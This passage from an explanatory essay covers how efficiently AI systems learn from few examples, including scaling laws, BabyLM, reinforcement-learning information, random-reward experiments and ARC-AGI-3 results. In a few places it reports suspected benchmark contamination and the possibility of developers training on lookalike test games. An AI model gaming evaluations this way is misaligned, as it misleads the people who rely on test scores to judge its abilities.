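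The formula works because a rule that is wrong on more than 5% of emails is unlikely to fit many random ones. Its chance of fitting one is less than 95%, and its chance of fitting 370 is less than 0.95³⁷⁰, or about six in a billion. Even if nearly all of the million rules are this bad, the chance that any of them fits all 370 emails is at most about 0.6%.

Doubling the number of candidate rules adds only 14 emails, but cutting the accepted error from 5% to 1% multiplies the number of emails by five.

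The result assumes that one of the candidate rules is exactly right and that the labels contain no mistakes. Most importantly, it assumes the labelled emails are a random sample of the kind the program will sort later. If the company launches a new product and customers start complaining in different words, the guarantee no longer holds, however many examples the program has seen. The formula covers the worst case, so a learner that chooses well among the rules that fit may need far fewer examples.

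Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same data. It can rule out candidates, as when the manager crossed ten words off her list, or just favour some of them. In the second case, ln(1/P) replaces ln|H| in the formula, where P is the probability the learner gave the correct rule before seeing any data. A strong bias therefore saves data only if it favours the correct rule. If P is one in eight, 134 emails are enough. If P is one in a billion, the learner needs 507, which is more than it would need with no preference.

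A learner can need even fewer examples if it chooses them itself. The manager could write 20 short emails, each containing just one of the words, and ask a colleague which of them are complaints. The answers would identify the rule exactly. This is called active learning, and people do it when they ask questions.

### How slowly loss falls with more data

In the manager's case, twice as many examples halve the error that the formula allows. Language models improve much more slowly. With model size set aside, the scaling law for loss becomes

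loss = E + b/Dᵝ

where D is again the amount of training text. The part of the loss above E is called the reducible loss. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fitted this formula to models that they had trained on between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens. They found values of β between 0.23 and 0.24. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/β) times as much data, which is 18 to 20 times as much, and halving it again takes another 18 to 20 times.

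Progress is probably this slow because much of what text contains is rare. A rule of grammar comes up in every paragraph, whereas a fact about a small town may come up once in a billion words. Once a model has learned the common things, it needs a lot more text to learn a few more of the rare ones.

### Children and language models

In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) use an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. That makes 24 to 84 million by age 12, which they round up to 100 million. The open model Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, roughly 300,000 times as much. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel counts reading as well and estimates that a person takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood, while the leading models take in tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, though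 his figures give between 50,000 and about a million.

These ratios compare learners at different levels. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens can answer far more questions about law, medicine and history than any 13-year-old. A fairer comparison would train a model on as much text as a child encounters and test what it can do.

In the BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words. A smaller track allows at most 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. In the first year, more than half of the text the organisers supplied was speech, including film subtitles and parents talking to children. The winning models did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and language understanding, so 100 million words seem to be enough to learn much of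 English grammar. Many teams ordered the text from easy to hard, but this rarely helped.

Some of this success came from training on the same text many times. For 2025, the organisers limited models to the equivalent of ten passes through the data, partly because dozens or hundreds of repetitions are unlike how children learn language. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no new model in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner, which they had retrained under the new limit. It scored 43.5 overall, compared with 39.0 for the best new model. The best new models did beat it in the 10-million-word track, by 42.3 to 37.4.

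The organisers also wanted to replace some of the fine-tuning in their tests with in-context learning, but the models had seen too little text to learn reliably from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mechanism for in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. So a language model seems to need far more text than a child hears before it can learn from a few examples.

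*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) shows which skills a model learns from 100 million words. It compares an ordinary model with one that also learns how to split words into pieces.

| Test | Guessing | Ordinary model | Model that learns to split words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 50.0 | 74.0 | 78.2 |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 50.0 | 52.4 | 55.4 |
| Working out the properties of new things | 50.0 | 53.1 | 57.8 |
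| Everyday physical common sense | 37.5 | 35.3 | 40.0 |
| Keeping track of objects as they move | 20.0 | 17.5 | 22.3 |

Both models learned a good deal of grammar, but on the other tests they did little better than guessing, and the ordinary model sometimes did worse.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, suggest why language models struggle to keep track of objects. Suppose someone in a passage moves a key from a drawer to a box. A model that has often seen "key" near "drawer" can predict most sentences about keys without learning to follow the move. If nearby words are usually enough to predict the answer, training does little to make the model use earlier ones. An AI research system called Qiushi Engine, working by itself, therefore hid more of the nearby words during training. On 8 September 2026, its model led the 10-million-word track with a score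 of 42.25, and the best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. The leading entries still scored between 17 and 29 on keeping track of objects, where guessing scores 20.

A child who has heard this many words knows where the key is. The gap between models and people is small for grammar and very large for some other skills, so no single ratio describes it well.

### Sutskever's explanation

In Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. He compared two students who both become good at competitive programming, one after 10,000 hours of practice and the other after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said models are like the first student because companies train them on every programming problem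 they can find.

Sutskever also considered whether evolution explains why people learn so quickly. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but much of driving is seeing. Sutskever thinks he could already recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. Our ancestors have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have helped people a great deal with both. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that. Since people learn these quickly and reliably too, he concluded that people might "just have better machine learning, period". He said he had ideas about what the missing principle was but couldn't discuss them.

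The argument from mathematics is suggestive, but people may learn mathematics with abilities that evolved for something else, such as language or a sense of space. AI systems have proved famous conjectures since the interview, but this doesn't refute Sutskever, because his complaint was about how much training they need to do such work.

### Is the comparison fair?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap comes from comparing experienced humans with untrained networks. Its best evidence is a 2018 experiment in which researchers disguised the keys, ladders and monsters in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize them by sight. People needed less than two minutes to finish the original game but more than 20 to finish the disguised version. Much of their speed in the original evidently came from what they already knew about keys and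 ladders.

Some of that knowledge comes from childhood and some from evolution. Patel doubts that evolution contributes much, because the human genome is far too small to store the equivalent of a large model's weights, which take up terabytes. Its three billion base pairs, at two bits each, hold about 750 megabytes, and only a small part of that concerns the brain. But a little of the right information can replace a lot of data. The manager used only ten yes-or-no facts to cross ten words off her list, and she then needed 139 fewer emails. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning instead of storing the results.

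The senses are another possible explanation, since children see and touch the things people are talking about. The essay estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the largest open text collections contain. Patel's estimate for all the senses is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than a model reads. The estimates differ so much mainly because it is unclear how to count what a person sees when each moment looks almost the same as the last.

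Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, has a better objection. He estimates that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, yet people born blind are just as intelligent as anyone else. The BabyLM results don't support the sensory explanation either. In the 2025 track that combined text with pictures, the only new entry did worse than the organisers' own models. This is weak evidence, though, because the organisers supplied the pictures in a processed form that may have held the models back.

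People also choose what to learn. A child can ask what a word means, but a model in pretraining has to learn from whatever text it is given next. The 2025 challenge tested something similar to asking by letting small models learn from a larger model's feedback. In the winning entry, the small model completed stories and the larger one rated them. The small model scored 37.6, compared with 43.5 for the best model that learned from text alone, so this kind of feedback has not yet worked better than ordinary training on text.

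The brain is also much bigger than any language model, with roughly 150 trillion connections, and larger models need less data to reach the same loss. But this effect has a limit. If model size and data each account for half of a model's reducible loss, an infinitely large model could have twice as much loss from data and still reach the same total, because it would have no loss from its size. With a data exponent β of 0.3, it would need a tenth of the data. Patel gives the same figure. A tenfold reduction would still leave a gap of at least 5,000, down from at least 50,000.

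Size may matter more for self-driving cars, because the network has to fit in the car. By the essay's estimate, Tesla's current computer has room for about 32 billion weights, thousands of times fewer than the brain's connections. Byrnes replies that no known algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after 18 years of videos, games and books. If one existed, he argues, companies would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what they did. This seems right as a description of current methods, though it doesn't show how far they are from being able to learn this way.

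Finally, one can treat pretraining as the equivalent of a person's evolution and childhood combined, and ask only how quickly a trained model learns something new. According to the essay, a leading model can often use an unfamiliar notation after a single example. Patel argues that even trained models need hundreds of experts to write examples for each new professional skill, whereas a programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. Both can be right, because the essay's example is in-context learning and Patel's is training that changes the weights. Models seem much closer to people at learning in context than at learning through training, but they lose what they learned in context when the conversation ends.

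### Getting more from the same text

For years, AI companies had little reason to use data sparingly, since collecting more text was cheaper than learning more from each page. This is changing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the computing power companies use for pretraining quadruples each year. They therefore studied how well a developer with unlimited computing power could train a model on a fixed set of 200 million tokens.

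The obvious approach is to train on the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, and that the benefit fades quickly after that. Kim and colleagues found that with too many passes, or too large a model, the loss on new text goes up. The model starts to memorise its training text, which is called overfitting.

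They reduced overfitting with much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling the weights towards zero. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, which reduces variance just as averaging many answers does.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss |
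|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of averaged models, each with 300 million weights | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of averaged models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

Standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to reach a loss of 3.17. Nobody can train infinitely many infinitely large models, so that loss is an extrapolation, as are all the others in the table except the first. The best result Kim and colleagues measured came from averaging five models with 1.4 billion weights each, which matched standard training on 3.75 times as much data. The averaged models don't all have to be kept, because one small model trained on the original text and text that eight others had written kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

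The methods also worked on an already pretrained model. Eight copies of a Llama model, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. One copy trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Part of the gain came from better training settings, which the copy with more data did not have.

These savings are large by the standards of the field, but the gap with people is at least ten thousand times larger. The value of β was nearly the same for all their methods. If that holds for larger datasets, the new methods will always save about the same proportion of data, and halving the reducible loss will still take 18 to 20 times as much data. Patel believes people learn along a different curve, and these results don't show models learning along it.

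Other researchers generate new training text from existing text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment in which a model learned to write new documents related to ones in its training data. Adding these documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have given.

Pre-pretraining trains a model on non-linguistic data before it learns from ordinary text. In a 2026 experiment, a model first learned to predict how cellular automata change. The rule was different each time, so the model had to infer it from the pattern it was shown. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model without this preparation. Preparing a model with about 160 million tokens of cellular automata helped more than using 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The automata contain no facts about the world,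 so the model must have gained a better inductive bias.

Some game-playing programs learn from very little experience. EfficientZero V2 builds its own model of a video game and plans ahead with it. After about two hours of play, it beat the human score in 15 of 26 Atari games. It did very badly in some games that require a lot of exploring, scoring 100 in Private Eye, where people score about 70,000. Byrnes objects that practice inside a program's own model should still count when the program is compared with people. Such practice reduces the number of real examples needed but requires more computing.

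### How little one attempt teaches

Sutskever said in the interview that in reinforcement learning, a model has to write a very long solution and then learns relatively little from it. We can measure the amount it learns in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose the answer to a problem is a single word, and the model gives the right word a probability of p. Pretraining shows the model the right word, which provides −log₂ p bits. Reinforcement learning shows it only whether its own attempt was right, which provides on average

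−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits.

| Model's chance of being right | Seeing the right answer | Seeing only whether an attempt was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A model learns very little from another failure when it almost always fails, or from another success when it almost always succeeds. It learns the most from problems it solves about half the time, but even those provide only one bit per attempt.

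Real attempts are also much longer than one word. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the upper limit for pretraining at about 16 bits per token, or about 11 once the model knows how common each token is. An attempt of 10,000 tokens with a single reward provides at most one bit in total. The difference in useful information is smaller, because much of what surprises a trained model, such as a stranger's phone number, is not worth learning.

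*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) responds to calculations of this kind by Ord and Patel. It points out that reinforcement learning often brings large gains within as few as ten weight updates, which would be impossible in pretraining. It argues that a reward provides few bits, but all of them are about succeeding at the task, unlike most of the bits in pretraining. As evidence, it notes that training a model to imitate its own successful solutions word by word works less well than rewarding it for them, although imitation provides far more bits.

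This is plausible, and the manager's emails show how a few bits can be enough. Twenty yes-or-no answers could pick out one rule only because she had already narrowed the possibilities to a million. Pretraining narrows the possibilities for a language model in the same way. Without it, reinforcement learning needs enormous amounts of practice. Programs that started from nothing took far more play to learn simple Atari games than the few minutes a person needs. This is also why training with rewards mostly strengthens what a model can already do.

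Sutskever suggests getting more out of each attempt with a value function, which estimates how well a task is going while it is still under way. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever thinks teenagers learn to drive so quickly because they have a reliable sense of how well they are doing and can correct themselves without a teacher. But he doesn't expect value functions to close the gap with people, because he thinks a model could learn the same things without one, only more slowly.

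## How well current systems learn from a few examples

Pretraining takes trillions of words, but a pretrained model can learn some new tasks from three labelled emails, one mathematics problem or a few dozen moves in a game. How impressive this is depends largely on how much of the task the model could already do.

### Examples in a prompt

During in-context learning, the model computes a set of numbers for each word as it reads the prompt, while its weights stay the same. These numbers contain whatever the model has learned from the examples, and they affect how it continues the text.

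In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that the model in effect works out which of the tasks it met in pretraining the examples come from. As a formula,

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | task) × P(task | examples)

where the sum runs over all the tasks the model can recognise. Suppose a prompt contains emails labelled A or B, and the intended rule is that complaints are A and enquiries are B. Before the first example, the model gives this rule a probability of 10% and some unrelated rule 90%. The intended rule predicts each label with 95% confidence, while the unrelated one is no better than a coin toss. The probability of the intended rule rises to 43% after three examples, 73% after five and 99% after ten. If it had started at one in a million, the model would need 22 examples just to think it more likely than not.

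This explains why a few examples are enough for familiar tasks, and why even examples with wrong answers can help. The method should fail on a really new rule, because the model initially assigns it almost no probability.

Real models don't follow the formula exactly. If they did, the order of independent examples would make no difference. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Tony Zhao and colleagues gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews, and its accuracy on new reviews ranged from 54% to 93% depending on the order of the four. Two years later, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that small formatting changes, such as to spacing or punctuation, could shift the accuracy of a Llama 2 model by up to 76 percentage points. These models are several generations old, but in the Princeton tests, rewording an instruction could still cause a much newer agent to make mistakes.

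ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a system can learn a new rule from its prompt. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. People take about five minutes per puzzle. GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% in ARC Prize's *Results*, and the best models from Google and Anthropic score within about two points of that.

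Some of that success probably comes from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it sent puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as grids of numbers, without mentioning colours or the name of the test. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours the puzzles use for those numbers, so it had evidently seen many of these puzzles in training. A developer can also have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, until the model has very little left to work out from a test puzzle's examples.

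Models do worse when they have to learn new information from a long text. *CL-bench* (2026) has 1,899 tasks based on 500 such texts, and the best model it tested, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7%. Newer models presumably do better. The scoring is also strict, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its requirements, which average almost 17 per task. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve about a quarter of the tasks. So GPT-5.1 may have learned most of each text even though it failed about three-quarters of the tasks.

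*From Context to Skills* (2026) tries to improve on this without changing the model's weights. One copy of the model writes problems about a text and another tries to solve them. From these attempts, they build a short file of advice that goes at the top of the prompt.

### A thousand worked solutions

Fine-tuning stores what a model learns in its weights. In early 2025, two teams found that about a thousand examples were enough to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues created s1 by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 problems paired with long solutions written by a Google reasoning model. The original Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME math competition. s1 solved 15, or 17 when the team made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait".

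The 1,000 problems came from a collection of 59,000. A model trained on the whole collection solved 16 of the 30 test problems, while one trained on 1,000 problems chosen at random solved 11. These differences are rough because the test was so small, but the extra 58,000 examples seem to have added very little.

The other team's model, LIMO, started from the same Qwen model and used 817 examples. It scored 57.1% on AIME, while a version trained on 100,000 less carefully chosen examples scored 6.5%. The team argued that the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining and that the examples taught it how to use that knowledge.

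### A single problem

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, went further and used one problem. The task is to find how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail, and the hardest step is finding the cube root of 2,048. They had a small Qwen mathematics model attempt the problem repeatedly and rewarded each right answer. The model's accuracy on 500 other problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about the same as after training on 1,200 problems. The answer key was slightly wrong, giving 12.8 instead of 12.7.

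A single problem about a sail could not teach a model enough mathematics to raise its score by 37.6 points. About 29 of those points came from the model learning to give its answers in the form the checker expected, which leaves 8.6 for better reasoning. Wang and colleagues concluded that the reasoning ability was "already buried in the base model".

If so, training on one problem should fail when the model has no existing ability for the training to bring out. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such training worked well on tasks that already suited the model, including some simple logic tasks for a Llama model, but brought almost no improvement on harder logic puzzles.

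### Rewards that mean nothing

Experiments with useless rewards provide striking evidence that training brings out existing abilities. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes several kinds of these rewards. A random reward is given by chance, regardless of the answer. An inverted reward goes only to wrong answers. Another kind rewards the model for repeating the wrong answer it gives most often to a problem.

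Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards in 2025. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on 500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so most of the 29.1-point gain must have come from abilities the model already had.

Random rewards should make each solution more probable about as often as less probable, so it is surprising that they have any effect. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the limit on how far one update can change a word's probability, which they argue favours whatever the model already tends to write. This Qwen model often reasons by writing computer code without running it, and it is more accurate when it does. Training raised the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%. To use made-up figures, if the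 model were right 70% of the time with code and 30% without, going from 65% code to 95% would raise its accuracy from 56% to 68%, even though it had not improved at either method.

One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each of the 500 problems, it completed the text of 54.6% of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. The rival explanation is that the model was strong to begin with, and its supporters think the effect of the limit is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that Qwen's mathematics models are so sensitive to prompt format that their starting accuracy and apparent gain can vary a lot between studies.

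However, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models, and sometimes made them worse. Most of Qwen's gains disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems, and on a set of problems Qwen could not have seen before, only correct rewards improved it reliably. The experiments therefore do not show that rewards teach nothing. Meaningless rewards seem to work for some models on some old tests, and the 21.4 points reflect the test as much as the model.

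*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to compare versions of a model saved at different points in its training. The earliest versions hardly improved whatever the rewards were. Later ones improved with correct rewards but only weakly with random ones. During mid-training, a separate stage that follows pretraining, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. Correct rewards therefore matter at least in the intermediate stage, when a model knows enough to learn from being told when it is right but not enough to improve much without being told.

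The thousand examples used to train s1 contain long solutions written by a stronger model, so they provide much more information than a random reward or even a correct one. But the success of this training still depended on what the Qwen model had learned in pretraining.

Only a network trained from scratch is sure to have no buried abilities. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a small one on about 1,000 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. After an hour and a half of training on one chip, it solved 44% of the test puzzles. It had also learned from the worked examples in those test puzzles, though not from their answers. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved 7%. The network did learn from little data, but what it learned is narrow. It can't do anything else, and Vakde says every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training ones.

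### Games without instructions

In all these cases somebody else chose the examples, but in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, a system has to find its own by acting. It plays simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of familiar objects such as keys and flowers, so knowledge of the world helps little.

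The score for a level is

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number taken by a typical person who completed it, with a cap just above 1. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first, so a system that matches people on the first four and fails the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. Only actions in the game count. A system can reason for as long as it likes between moves, so this measures sample efficiency and ignores compute efficiency.

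Comparisons with people need some care. The Foundation describes the games as fully solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A score of 100% means matching a typical finisher, not a typical tester, on every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who finished every level but took 44% more actions than the baseline would get about the same score.

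The best model scored 0.5% at the launch. The table shows later scores on games that the Foundation keeps private, using two setups. A setup is the software that sends the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

| Model | Date of result, 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
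| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the recent figures for the standard setup come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Mowshowitz had earlier given a figure of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra on the adapted setup used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicted the Foundation's expectation that AI would still need more actions than people even once it could win. Models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. On this measure, at least, the best models now learn from less experience than people.

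They need far more computing to do it. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The Foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

### What the setup contributes

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one that differs in what the model can remember. On the standard setup, it can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but it loses its private reasoning after every move. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning, and when the record gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary.

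OpenAI investigated after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in July. The model could see a list of its past moves and brief comments, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every move. The list also lost its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text.

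Extra reasoning also made less difference when the model had memory. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum, though oddly it scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none. On the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. On the standard setup, the model probably used much of its reasoning to recover what it had already worked out a move earlier.

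The adapted setup contains no advice about the games, and OpenAI uses the same two features in its ordinary products, so it would be unfair to call it a trick. Setups that do have human strategies built in can raise scores on one game without helping on another. Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build setups around three of the public games, then tried them on the others. On a variant of one game, a setup from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On a different game, the model scored 0% with or without the setup.

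A setup can also give the model a general method for learning, without information about any particular game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games. The score is slightly inflated because the team used the stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

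### New learning or old practice?

A model could do well on ARC-AGI-3 because it learns quickly from a few moves, or because it has played thousands of similar games in training. The Foundation warned from the beginning that developers could generate lookalike games and train on them, as it believes happened with the earlier puzzles, either by accident or on purpose. The public games had also been available for months before GPT-6 Astra came out.

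The Foundation keeps the test games private and has agreements with developers not to retain them, though it accepts that a little may leak over time. It also built the private games around different mechanics from the public ones. The designers considered two games too alike if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs.

A large gap between public and private scores would suggest overfitting, but it is hard to say what gap to expect. In March the Foundation wrote that the public games were easier, whereas ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

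The speed of the improvement could support either view. OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 99.9% in under two months. Such a fast rise might suggest practice on similar games, though the change of setup accounts for part of it and the new model was much stronger in other ways. Google and Anthropic also passed 97% by November, so either several companies practised for the same test or the ability came with general progress.

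Other results suggest that learning a rule from given examples and learning a game by playing it are separate skills. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had a similar gap, with 78.1% and 5.8%. Part of the gap may be due to the setup, since losing earlier reasoning hurts a model's performance more in a long game than in a single puzzle.

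OpenAI points to another game, Slay the Spire 2, which came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. The model still beat a randomised challenge in it. This is good evidence that the model had not memorised the game, but the sequel shares a lot with the original, which people have written about at length.

A system can benefit from practice and still be a quick learner. Somebody who has played hundreds of puzzle games will pick up the next one faster, but still has to find out what its buttons do. Even if Astra had trained on a million similar games, it still had to discover the rules of each private game, and it did so in a small number of moves. Practice would give it a strong inductive bias for games of this kind. It is uncertain whether it would learn as fast in a setting that no developer had prepared it for. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence,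 because every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most real-world situations.

### What lasts after the session

Playing a game doesn't change Astra's weights. What it learns about the game is in the session record and in its notes, which it writes in its own shorthand, with object coordinates and lists of planned moves. If nobody saves these, Astra starts the next session without what it learned.

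Saving findings to files works surprisingly well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry whose agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The files remain when the model's context fills up and is cleared. The system used an open Qwen model on a single chip, without internet access, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Its weights did not change in response to the test games.

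One model can even use notes written by another. In Bedi's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (2026), GPT-5.6 wrote manuals for the 25 public games, and Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% on the same games using them. This shows that text can preserve what a model has learned, much as a walkthrough does for a person, but it doesn't show how much lessons from these games would help with a new one.

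The model also has to reread written notes each time, and a wrong rule in the file will mislead the model in every later session that relies on it. Notes are also a poor way to store skills that are hard to put into words, just as a manual is a poor way to learn to ride a bicycle.

What a model learns in use becomes part of the model only if a developer trains on it. Frieder's system records every token its agents write for later use in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and one of its submissions for each test used weights from reinforcement learning. But as discussed earlier, a model learns little from each attempt in this kind of training. An agent can learn the rule of a game in thirty moves and use it immediately, while adding the same rule to the weights may take many recorded games and a separate round of training.

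## What a few examples leave undetermined

An agent that works out a game's rules in thirty moves has seen only a small part of the game. Many other sets of rules would have produced the same results for those moves, so the moves alone do not determine which set the agent settles on. How it plays from then on depends on that choice.

### Sixty-four rules that fit

For a smaller example of the problem, suppose the manager's complaints program looks at only four yes-or-no features of an email: whether it mentions a refund, whether it contains an exclamation mark, whether the sender is an existing customer, and whether it is longer than a hundred words. There are 2⁴, or 16, possible kinds of email. A rule labels each kind as a complaint or not, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules.

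The manager labels one email from each of ten kinds. Each of the other six kinds could be a complaint or not, so 64 rules agree with all her labels. For any one of those six kinds, 32 of the rules classify it as a complaint and 32 do not, so her labels don't show which it is. Even if she labeled five more kinds, two rules would remain, and they would disagree about the last kind.

The program still picks a rule, and only its inductive bias can determine which one. A program biased toward short rules might pick "mentions a refund", while one that copies the label of the most similar labelled email might pick a different rule. Both rules would fit all ten labelled kinds. Someone who knows the labels but not the program's bias can only guess at random how it will label each of the other six kinds, with one chance in 64 of getting them all right.

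Picking one rule out of 65,536 takes 16 bits of information. Ten labels provide ten of those bits, and the bias has to supply the other six. A program that settles on a rule after three labels gets 13 bits from its bias. So a learner that needs fewer examples relies more on its bias, and someone trying to predict its behaviour from the examples has less information.

The manager's earlier task, with 20 words, looked easier only because she had supplied most of the bias. Twenty words give about a million kinds of email, and the number of possible rules for labelling them has more than 300,000 digits. She cut this to about a million rules by assuming that a complaint contains at least one of certain words, so she needed her 370 labelled emails only to choose among those rules.

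### When the observer shares the bias

Suppose a computer accepts some numbers up to 100, including 2, 8, 16 and 64, and rejects the others. Most people will expect it to accept 32 and reject 10. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum used this example in the 1990s to study how people learn from so few examples.

This is partly because four examples can be stronger evidence than they look. Between 2 and 100 there are 50 even numbers and six powers of two. If somebody draws the examples at random from the numbers the rule allows, any particular sequence of four powers of two has a probability of (1/50)⁴ under "even numbers" and (1/6)⁴ under "powers of two", which is about 4,800 times as high.

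But "powers of two except 32" allows only five numbers, so by the same calculation it fits about twice as well as "powers of two". Hardly anyone would guess it, because it seems absurd before any numbers appear. A learner and an observer who both find it absurd will agree about 32 after seeing four examples. The learner then needs few examples and is easy to predict, and it is right if the actual rule is an ordinary one.

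Learning from few examples therefore makes a system unpredictable only to people who don't know its bias. Language models learned from human text, so they probably share many of our ideas about which rules are absurd. People can also learn a system's bias by watching how it has generalised before. Results so far are mixed on how well this works in practice.

### The same score, different behaviour

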